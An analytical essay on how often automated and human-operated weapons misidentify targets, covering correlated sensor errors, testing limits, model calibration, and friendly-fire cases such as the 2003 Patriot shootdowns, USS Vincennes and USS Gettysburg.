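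Extra sensors help only as far as their mistakes are independent. In the example of 1,000 tracks, a track flagged by one sensor has a one in three probability of being hostile. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags it, and the two sensors make independent mistakes, that probability rises to about 96%. If the second sensor repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at one in three. That could happen because both sensors feed the same classifier or take their position from the same faulty navigation signal. The crew's screen looks the same in either case. The many checks that failed to stop Petrov's false alarm probably had this weakness, because they presumably examined the same misleading satellite signal.

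### One fault in every weapon

Identical software can cause the same mistake across a whole force. Suppose that 100 batteries encounter the same unusual situation and that each has a 5% chance of firing by mistake. If separate crews decide independently, about five batteries fire, and the chance that more than 15 do is well under one in 1,000. If the batteries all run the same program on the same data, there is a 95% chance that none fires and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The average number of mistaken firings is five in both cases, but the shared program makes a catastrophic mass firing far more likely.

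In practice, crews do not err entirely independently, because they share training, orders and rumours. Copies of a program may also give different answers, because batteries in different places see an aircraft from different angles. Still, crews can differ a great deal. Only one of about thirty Soviet command centres that received a false alert in the mid-1970s obeyed it. Thirty copies of a program that accepted the order as valid would all have obeyed it.

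According to Scharre, a single faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. He considers this one of the main differences between autonomous weapons and weapons that need a person's approval for each attack. If other weapons of the same type had the same fault, large numbers could fail at once, which he calls a risk of "mass fratricide". The cause might be a software error, hacking, or an unexpected interaction with the surroundings.

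A force cannot rely on a second, similar model to catch the first one's mistakes. Engineers sometimes train two detectors and treat disagreement as a warning. Zang and colleagues point out that if the two share training data and design, they may make the same mistake, and comparing them will not reveal it. A force could buy software from two suppliers who use different data, but this would cost more, and both suppliers may also have trained their models on the same few public datasets.

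Identical software is easier to correct than crews, whom a commander has to retrain one by one. Engineers can fix every copy with one update, but only after someone notices the fault.

### What testing can prove

Before fielding a weapon, a force can run trials and count the mistaken shots, but even a perfect record can't show that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − q)^3000, which is 5% when q is about 0.001. After 3,000 trials without a mistaken shot, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

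A weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken shot in 1,000 encounters, since 1 − 0.999^1000 is about 0.63. The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but testers cannot rule out 1 in 1,000 from the trials. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 5%, they would need about 58,000 trials without a mistake. If the original trials had included one mistaken shot, testers would need about 4,700 trials in total to establish the same limit of 1 in 1,000.

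The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but they may not be. Flying the same aircraft past the same radar 3,000 times on clear afternoons reveals little about how the radar performs in rain or with other aircraft. Image collections have a similar problem. Shaya notes that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A tester who splits a collection at random may therefore test a model on images almost identical to the ones it learned from.

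The statistical limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. In Shaya's table, the error rate for whole images rises from 3.2% in the training scenes to 77.2% in new ones, about 24 times as high. Nobody knows whether a weapon's rate of mistaken shots would rise by a similar factor. If the rate were only ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000, the 63% chance would apply to 100 encounters instead of 1,000.

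Running more trials in more places helps, and some faults will show up only that way. But Scharre argues that a complex system can interact with itself and its surroundings in too many ways for anyone to check them all. Examining the software directly does not yet solve this problem. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with nuclear missiles, which inspectors could tell apart by measuring neutrons. They write that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

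### Remedies and their limits

Recalibration cannot correct a wrong classification, but lowering its confidence score may be enough to stop a weapon from firing. If engineers learn that classifications scored at 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, they can lower the score to 0.70, and a weapon with a higher firing threshold will hold fire. To learn this, they need labelled examples from the new conditions, and someone has to check radar echoes by hand or against other sources, which takes time. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) makes a similar objection to methods that rely on information about the new conditions, since in practice those conditions may be varied and unknown.

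Some methods do not need such data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight non-military tasks, such as reading chest X-rays. Adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration examples improved calibration for single models. Averaging the answers of several models was among the most effective methods, and models that began from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a newer training method with a lower ECE than most of the methods it was compared with at every level of distortion, though the tests used small benchmark images.

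But Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration in new conditions often worsened it in familiar ones. A force that adjusted a weapon for unexpected conditions might then get less reliable confidence scores in the conditions it had planned for. Averaging several models also does little to correct a mistake they all make.

Engineers could instead try to detect when a model has become unreliable. Zang and colleagues propose comparing the mix of targets and clutter that a detector reports with the mix in its training data. They report that this method estimated performance better than earlier ones on measured radar data. But if a raid begins and the real share of targets jumps, a detector that is working perfectly will appear to be failing. They acknowledge that engineers generally cannot determine how well a detector is performing from unlabelled data and its own outputs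 without further assumptions.

One approach is to check whether each input is unlike the training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes systems that compute an uncertainty score to do this. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), researchers repeatedly ran a classifier of landmines and unexploded shells with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much its answers varied. The uncertainty rose from 0.278 for a slightly altered image to 0.555 as the alterations grew. But some ordinary images that the model classified correctly also had high uncertainty, so a strict limit on uncertainty would reject some correct answers. If unfamiliar objects are rare, most warnings about them will be false, and crews may start to ignore the warnings.

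The viewing angle of a radar image is normally known, so the system can calculate how far it is from the nearest angle in the training images of each vehicle. Shaya proposes that the system refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This simpler check is sometimes enough and doesn't require a better network, but it would not catch a decoy or an unfamiliar background.

The last remedy is to have a model report "unknown" instead of naming a target when its score falls below a minimum set by the designers. This lets a weapon wait, and it works best when another sensor or a person can take a second look. But if the minimum applies to the same confidence score, it does not stop confident errors. In the earlier example, a model with a minimum score of 0.9 would still have named all 50 of the targets with a score of 0.95, including the 15 that were not hostile.

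Declining carries the same risk as waiting. In addition, an enemy who learns that a weapon holds fire on unfamiliar objects has a reason to look unfamiliar, and commanders who watch real targets escape may lower the minimum score. A loitering munition without a radio link cannot refer a doubtful target to anyone, so its designers must decide in advance how many real targets they are willing to let escape.

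## Why did Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases, the Patriot crews thought they were firing at an incoming missile. A US F-16 also fired a missile at a Patriot radar. Several inquiries followed, so these mistaken engagements are better documented than most, although the full version of the Pentagon's main review is secret.

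Two soldiers sit at screens in a Patriot battery's control cabin. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats and an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, which makes Patriot a supervised autonomous weapon. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

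### The Tornado, 23 March

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, gives the most detailed account. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its flight profile matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

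The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had reason to believe that a missile would hit them before they could check again.

The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew was working without direct links to its headquarters. In the board's account, people launched the missile rather than the computer firing by itself.

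US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a similar verdict on the Patriot crew, finding that they had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, whereas the British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors.

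### The F-16, 24 March

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the same kind of weapon the crew in Kuwait thought they were shooting at. Central Command told Fox News that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*) that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may have thought it was Iraqi. The Defense Science Board also says the battery was mistaken for an enemy one. Its summary does not give Patriot's classification of the F-16, the IFF reply or the time available to decide. According to an unconfirmed report in StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar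 and launcher on automatic.

Pilots were already nervous about Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes a history of the air war that describes how aircrews reacted when a Patriot radar locked onto them. They dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and frantically called radar planes to get the battery to break its lock. In the F-16 incident, a person made the mistaken engagement, but it began when a friendly battery treated the aircraft as a possible target.

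### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted an extra check before any Patriot fired. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that batteries therefore put their launchers on standby while the computer stayed in automatic mode. The system could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years, and he led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

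Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account, in which one Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were watching one real missile.

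Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been with the second battery's battalion earlier in the war, adds details from unnamed Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (2004). He reports that the battery's screen showed a track with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone had checked. They killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

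Accounts differ on who decided to fire. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush. Riggs's sources also describe an automatic launch after an order to ready the launchers, which makes Hawley's version more plausible. If it is right, a supervised autonomous weapon fired when nobody meant it to. The standby rule was supposed to provide a second look before firing, but in automatic mode an order to get ready was enough to launch a missile.

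It is also uncertain what the radar had detected. Central Command said operators mistook the aircraft for a missile but, according to the Post, did not explain how. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no missile. The Patriot's interceptor, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight, searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. None of these accounts mentions an IFF reply, and if the track was false, there may have been nothing at that position to reply. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries close together had picked up each other's radar signals and that their computers had matched the resulting false targets to real aircraft. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the question may never be settled.

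### Separating the causes

The two shootdowns had different causes at the classification stage. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile using criteria that covered many kinds of these missiles from around the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado, but they would not have helped the F/A-18. Patriot classified that aircraft as a ballistic missile because of a false track, which no change to the criteria could have corrected.

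IFF failed on both sides of the Tornado engagement. It has several modes, including Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF system had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that gave the crew no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the aircraft started its engines, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The Patriot battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board counted the missing codes as another cause, though a power failure on the Tornado might have disabled both modes. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war as a whole, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

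The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. Better links to other units might have given the crew a fuller picture of the airspace, which the British board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return, but the planners who wrote them had not taken the Patriots' positions into account. The board thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if they had.

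The Patriot crews involved in shooting down the F/A-18 had more contact with one another, which made them more confident in a mistake. If Postol is right about the interference, the batteries' radars were causing each other's errors, so agreement between the batteries was very weak evidence that they were right.

The automatic setting mattered most in the F/A-18 case. Hawley traces it to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot's designers adapted Safeguard's logic for much busier airspace. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found the logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed in the 1991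 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode was almost all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the computer's decision.

Mistakes were also likely because friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Those two mistakes made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The board wrote that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was "a poor match" for this war.

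### Training and trust

According to the British board, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised spotting false alarms much less than recognising generic threats. Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. He argues that success in 1991 made the Army complacent and that it then reduced the training and experience of its operators. He has a stake in this explanation because he had warned of the problem in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system.

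However, trust in the system does not fully explain the shootdowns. Riggs reports that Patriot screens showed hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment, so crews must have dismissed nearly all of them. At another battery, about 100 miles south of the one that shot down White, the label on his flight leader's F/A-18 changed from unknown track to ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time, and they held fire while they looked at the flight data. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot down White showed 15 tracks labelled as ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. According to Riggs's sources, the tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

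Writers often describe the shootdowns as cases of automation bias, which means following a machine when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The F/A-18 shootdown fits that description fairly well, because the Patriot crew could have checked the object's speed by pressing one button. The Tornado shootdown is a doubtful case, because the crew that fired had very little to go on besides a missile symbol and the lack of an IFF reply. A sceptical operator might have fired too.

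### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare Patriot with Aegis, the air-defence system on many US Navy warships. They find that the computers can do much the same things:

| What the computer does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves operators to identify each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies tracks | Automatic identification | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines |
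| Picks out threats for operators to engage | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine |
| Fires unless an operator stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine |

The Army and Navy gave their operators different roles. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it also tells sailors who are short of time and get no correct IFF reply to assume that the contact is an enemy.

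Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and that these choices can build in automation bias. Their evidence supports the first claim well. The second is plausible but harder to establish by comparing two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 with one by an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, in 1988. An isolated desert battery and a warship with a full combat team differ in much more than doctrine, and nobody has counted how many friendly aircraft each system tracked without firing. The Patriot crews that held fire in April 2003 also belonged to the same Army as those that fired.

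Their broader conclusion, that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, needs much less evidence, because one case of mistaken human approval is enough to support it. They report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. But the comparison cannot show whether the Army's or the Navy's arrangement leads to fewer mistaken shots.

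### What changed afterwards

The first change after the F/A-18 shootdown came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units. It barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get permission to engage a ballistic missile. Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more that it needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

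The British changes dealt mostly with IFF. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The US Defense Science Board proposed fixing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions.

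The US Army said in 2005 that it was changing hardware, software and tactics, but gave few details. Hawley thinks the Army's most important step was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make the same kinds of mistakes as in 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

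Tests also had to include enough friendly aircraft. After trials in 2004 and 2005, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, noted that evaluating a whole Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A trial with only enemy missiles would show how well Patriot hits missiles, but not whether it would fire on friendly aircraft, the mistake that killed three airmen.

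### What the case can show about machine learning

Patriot classified targets by written rules in 2003, so its record doesn't show how often a neural network would confuse an aircraft with a missile. A network trained on enough examples of both might have recognised a Tornado descending to land, but it might also have made mistakes that no written rule would produce.

Much of what went wrong lay outside the classifier, so better recognition would not have fixed it. With a learned model, the Mode 1 codes would still have been missing and the communications equipment would still not have arrived. Given only a false track with the speed and path of a ballistic missile, the model would probably have classified it as a ballistic missile, as Patriot did. An order to make the launchers ready would still have caused them to fire if the computer was in automatic mode.

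Hawley complains that people who build newer automated systems often assume they can learn nothing from older ones. His evidence on crews, training and command should apply to newer systems too, because none of it depends on how the software reaches its answer. His point about brittleness may not carry over as directly, because he describes algorithms that give all-or-nothing answers, whereas a neural network can give a doubtful track a middling score. Those scores would help only if they were low when the network was wrong, and neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers in unfamiliar conditions.

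Investigators would also find it harder to explain an error made by a learned model. The British board could compare the Tornado's descent with the criteria in Patriot's computer, see that they matched, and explain why the criteria were too broad. A neural network has no such list of criteria to check. Investigators could run similar flights through it and count its mistakes, but they might not find out which feature of the descent caused the error or which other aircraft were at risk.

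## Do people make fewer mistaken shots than machines?

In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a computer labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile before any soldier acted. The crews of two US warships, and apparently a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, have also shot down civilian or friendly aircraft that people had misidentified. There seem to be no good public figures for how often people make this mistake, so it is hard to say whether machines would make it less often.

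### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Both airliners and Iranian fighters used that airport, and the ship's crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The captain gave permission to fire, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on the plane.

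The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recorded data that its air-defence system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed steadily along an established air route and transmitted a civilian code. People sometimes say that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter, but it was sailors in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, who reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. One sailor also reported a military code associated with F-14s. He had probably picked it up from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to the range of the airfield. The inquiry thought that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led the men to distort what they read without realising it.

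The display made the aircraft's altitude easier to misread. The large screens did not show it, so officers had to read it as a number on a small one, and the inquiry suggested showing directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An automatic rule that used the recorded altitude and transponder code might have spared the airliner. But nobody knows how its designers would have programmed it to treat an aircraft that was heading for the ship and not answering radio warnings.

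### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea in December 2024. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen, had tried to attack Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, describes a night when many small things went wrong.

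The carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets on the evening of 21 December. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share tracks, then failed for about three hours. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. When the jets headed back to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

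The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch was changing in the cruiser's combat information centre at the time, and that a helicopter landing reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar. The ship's IFF system and the radar on an early-warning aircraft also malfunctioned. The returning F/A-18s appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

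Gettysburg fired two missiles shortly before 11.30 p.m. Greenwich time, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the first jet watched the launch and thought the ship was aiming at a drone they were also looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit. The second missile missed another F/A-18 by about 100 feet. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

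Some people in the strike group had information that could have stopped the attack sooner. A military lawyer on its staff noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that sailors did not challenge a mistaken judgement firmly enough. The cruiser, Gettysburg, had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand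 when or how the aircraft would return.

Investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy removed Hodges from command. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own list of faults. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 and IFF had been failing for weeks, but the crew still assumed they were working. The Navy has since spent $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much weight the investigators gave to equipment faults.

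Kahn and colleagues had contrasted Patriot with Aegis ships, where several qualified sailors work to identify a track. Gettysburg had those sailors, but they did not correct the mistake. An automatic system with the same radar picture and faulty IFF might also have fired. But it might have held fire if its designers had programmed it to ignore missing IFF replies after a run of faults, which is roughly what the crew should have done.

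### Kuwait, March 2026

Much less is known about the loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran. All six airmen ejected safely. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) quotes US Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down the jets just after 7 a.m. local time, during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

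The Wall Street Journal soon reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the US F-15s. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* attributes this to a US official. The Greek news site Zougla's *Wall Street Journal* says the newspaper had three sources familiar with the initial findings and that Reuters could not verify the story. Reports blaming a fighter and reports blaming air defences could both be true, since a fighter on patrol can be part of a country's air defences.

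The matter was still unsettled seven months later. Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated in May, without qualification, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. But Financial Express' *US Iran war losses* reported that the Congressional Research Service's list of 5 October still described the incident as apparent friendly fire and cited Central Command's account. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reported in March that Kuwait had opened its own investigation, but neither government appears to have published its findings.

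According to Antena 3's summary of the Journal's report, Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and treated the F-15s as hostile when they appeared on radar. An Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers in Kuwait the day before. A former US Air Force pilot quoted by NDTV found the mistake "perplexing". He said a pilot on an air-defence mission begins with an IFF challenge, an F-15E is hard to confuse with an Iranian aircraft, and failure to reply would not by itself justify an attack. It is unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on.

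If the Journal is right, a human pilot repeated the same mistake three times, much as Scharre fears a faulty autonomous weapon would. But seeing the jets and misjudging them is a different mistake from firing at a distance because a controller had already declared them hostile. Until someone publishes what the pilot knew, the case is weak evidence about human judgement.

### Misidentification in Afghanistan

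Most mistaken attacks get far less attention than these shootdowns. CNA (2018), a non-profit that studies military operations for the US government, reported that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In those cases, soldiers hit the people they were aiming at but were wrong about who those people were. Most of the other casualties were bystanders to attacks on real military targets.

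In one example from May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar Province saw figures on a nearby ridge who seemed to be digging. The post had been under attack every day for a week. One figure appeared to have a weapon slung over the back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers assumed they were men. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack on the girls killed one and wounded four.

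In Uruzgan Province in February 2010, a US drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours before helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. Analysts at another site had told the drone crew that there were children in the group. The long observation did not help because this information never reached the troops on the ground who had to decide whether to attack. The helicopter pilots stopped the attack when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that they were women.

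CNA gives the "about half" figure without a number of cases, a range of years or a source. Even if it is accurate, it measures how casualties divide by cause, not how often soldiers misidentify targets. The same is true of CNA's figure for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%. If the enemy had caused twice as many casualties, that share would have been under 10%, even with American troops being no more careful.

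CNA mainly recommends using human judgement earlier, so that soldiers have fewer decisions to make under fire. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan worked harder to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, and it placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and bombs less often. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. Many things changed at once, so it is difficult to know how much each measure achieved.

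Machine learning could support the same approach. CNA suggests using it to study patterns of civilian life and to estimate the harm an attack would do. Software with data on when villagers in Kunar cut grass might have given the soldiers a reason to doubt what they saw. CNA also argues that if autonomous weapons made fewer mistaken attacks than other weapons, the law might require states to use them. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, which could include choosing the less error-prone weapon.

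### Heller and Bo

Some critics of autonomous weapons would reject that argument however accurate the weapons became. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person.

Heller rejects this objection because people program the weapon's targeting rules, so in his view a human has already decided to kill. He also disagrees with critics who say machines lack the understanding to obey the laws of war, because he thinks they compare machines with an idealised soldier. He expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law better than real soldiers "ever have or ever will", and says this is only a matter of time.

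Vincennes and Kunar support Heller's point that danger distorts people's judgement. But psychological research on human error cannot show how often machines will err, and his forecast depends on sensors and software continuing to improve. He also acknowledges a serious objection to these weapons, that states may go to war more readily if machines reduce casualties. A weapon that made fewer mistakes per encounter could then cause more in total.

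Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that anyone can make the comparison Heller relies on. Armed forces keep much of the relevant information secret, and adequate statistics on human targeting mistakes do not exist. States have not agreed what error rate would be tolerable in a machine, and test results may not hold in the next war. She adds that obeying the law takes more than recognising objects, since an attacker may have to judge whether a fighter is surrendering or whether a civilian has stopped taking part in the fighting.

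The lack of statistics equally undermines the prediction that machines will do better and any confident claim that a person at the trigger is safer.

Bo also argues that human and machine errors are hard to separate. People label the training data and choose the assumptions, such as treating frequent changes of phone number as one sign that someone is a combatant. Machines in turn shape what people believe and decide. CNA, for example, lists the Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 in 2003 as a case of fallible human judgement, but another analyst could just as reasonably count it as a machine error, because the launcher fired automatically. The Gettysburg case is also hard to classify, because the IFF was broken and the crew trusted it.

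The two also disagree about blame. Heller thinks that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime, and an accident with an autonomous weapon is no different. Bo replies that the word "mistake" can hide failures throughout an organisation, and courts and investigators tend to blame the nearest operator. After the Gettysburg incident, the admiral commanding US naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote that he too had failed, because he had not properly assessed the risks building up in the strike group.

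Bo is right that it makes little sense to compare a person with a machine when most weapons involve both. But investigators could compare whole arrangements, such as a crew with simple displays, the same crew with software that recommends targets, and a supervised autonomous weapon. They would count the mistaken shots under each arrangement, without having to attribute each one to the people or the equipment.

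### What a fair comparison would need

To calculate an error rate, investigators need to know how many chances a crew or weapon had to make a mistake. In the 2003 war, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights. Even if every flight had passed within range of a Patriot, which is unlikely, two shootdowns are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 170,000 flights to 1 in 5,700. Investigators would need to observe the Patriot and another system over roughly 900,000 flights each to have a good chance of showing that the other system was half as likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

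A fair comparison also requires people and machines to face the same conditions. Suppose a crew wrongly fires at 1% of harmless aircraft in quiet airspace and 10% in crowded airspace, while a machine wrongly fires at 2% and 20%. Commanders trust the machine less, so they use it for 900 encounters with harmless aircraft in quiet airspace and only 100 in crowded airspace. The crew gets the opposite mix. The machine then makes 38 mistakes in 1,000 encounters and the crew makes 91, so the machine looks safer even though its error rate is twice the crew's in both kinds of airspace.

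CNA describes a study of Afghanistan which found that drones, which people controlled remotely, had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft, although the drones had very precise cameras and weapons. The result surprised many people. CNA attributes it to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, so the aircraft alone do not explain the difference. CNA also notes that the result applies only to that period and setting.

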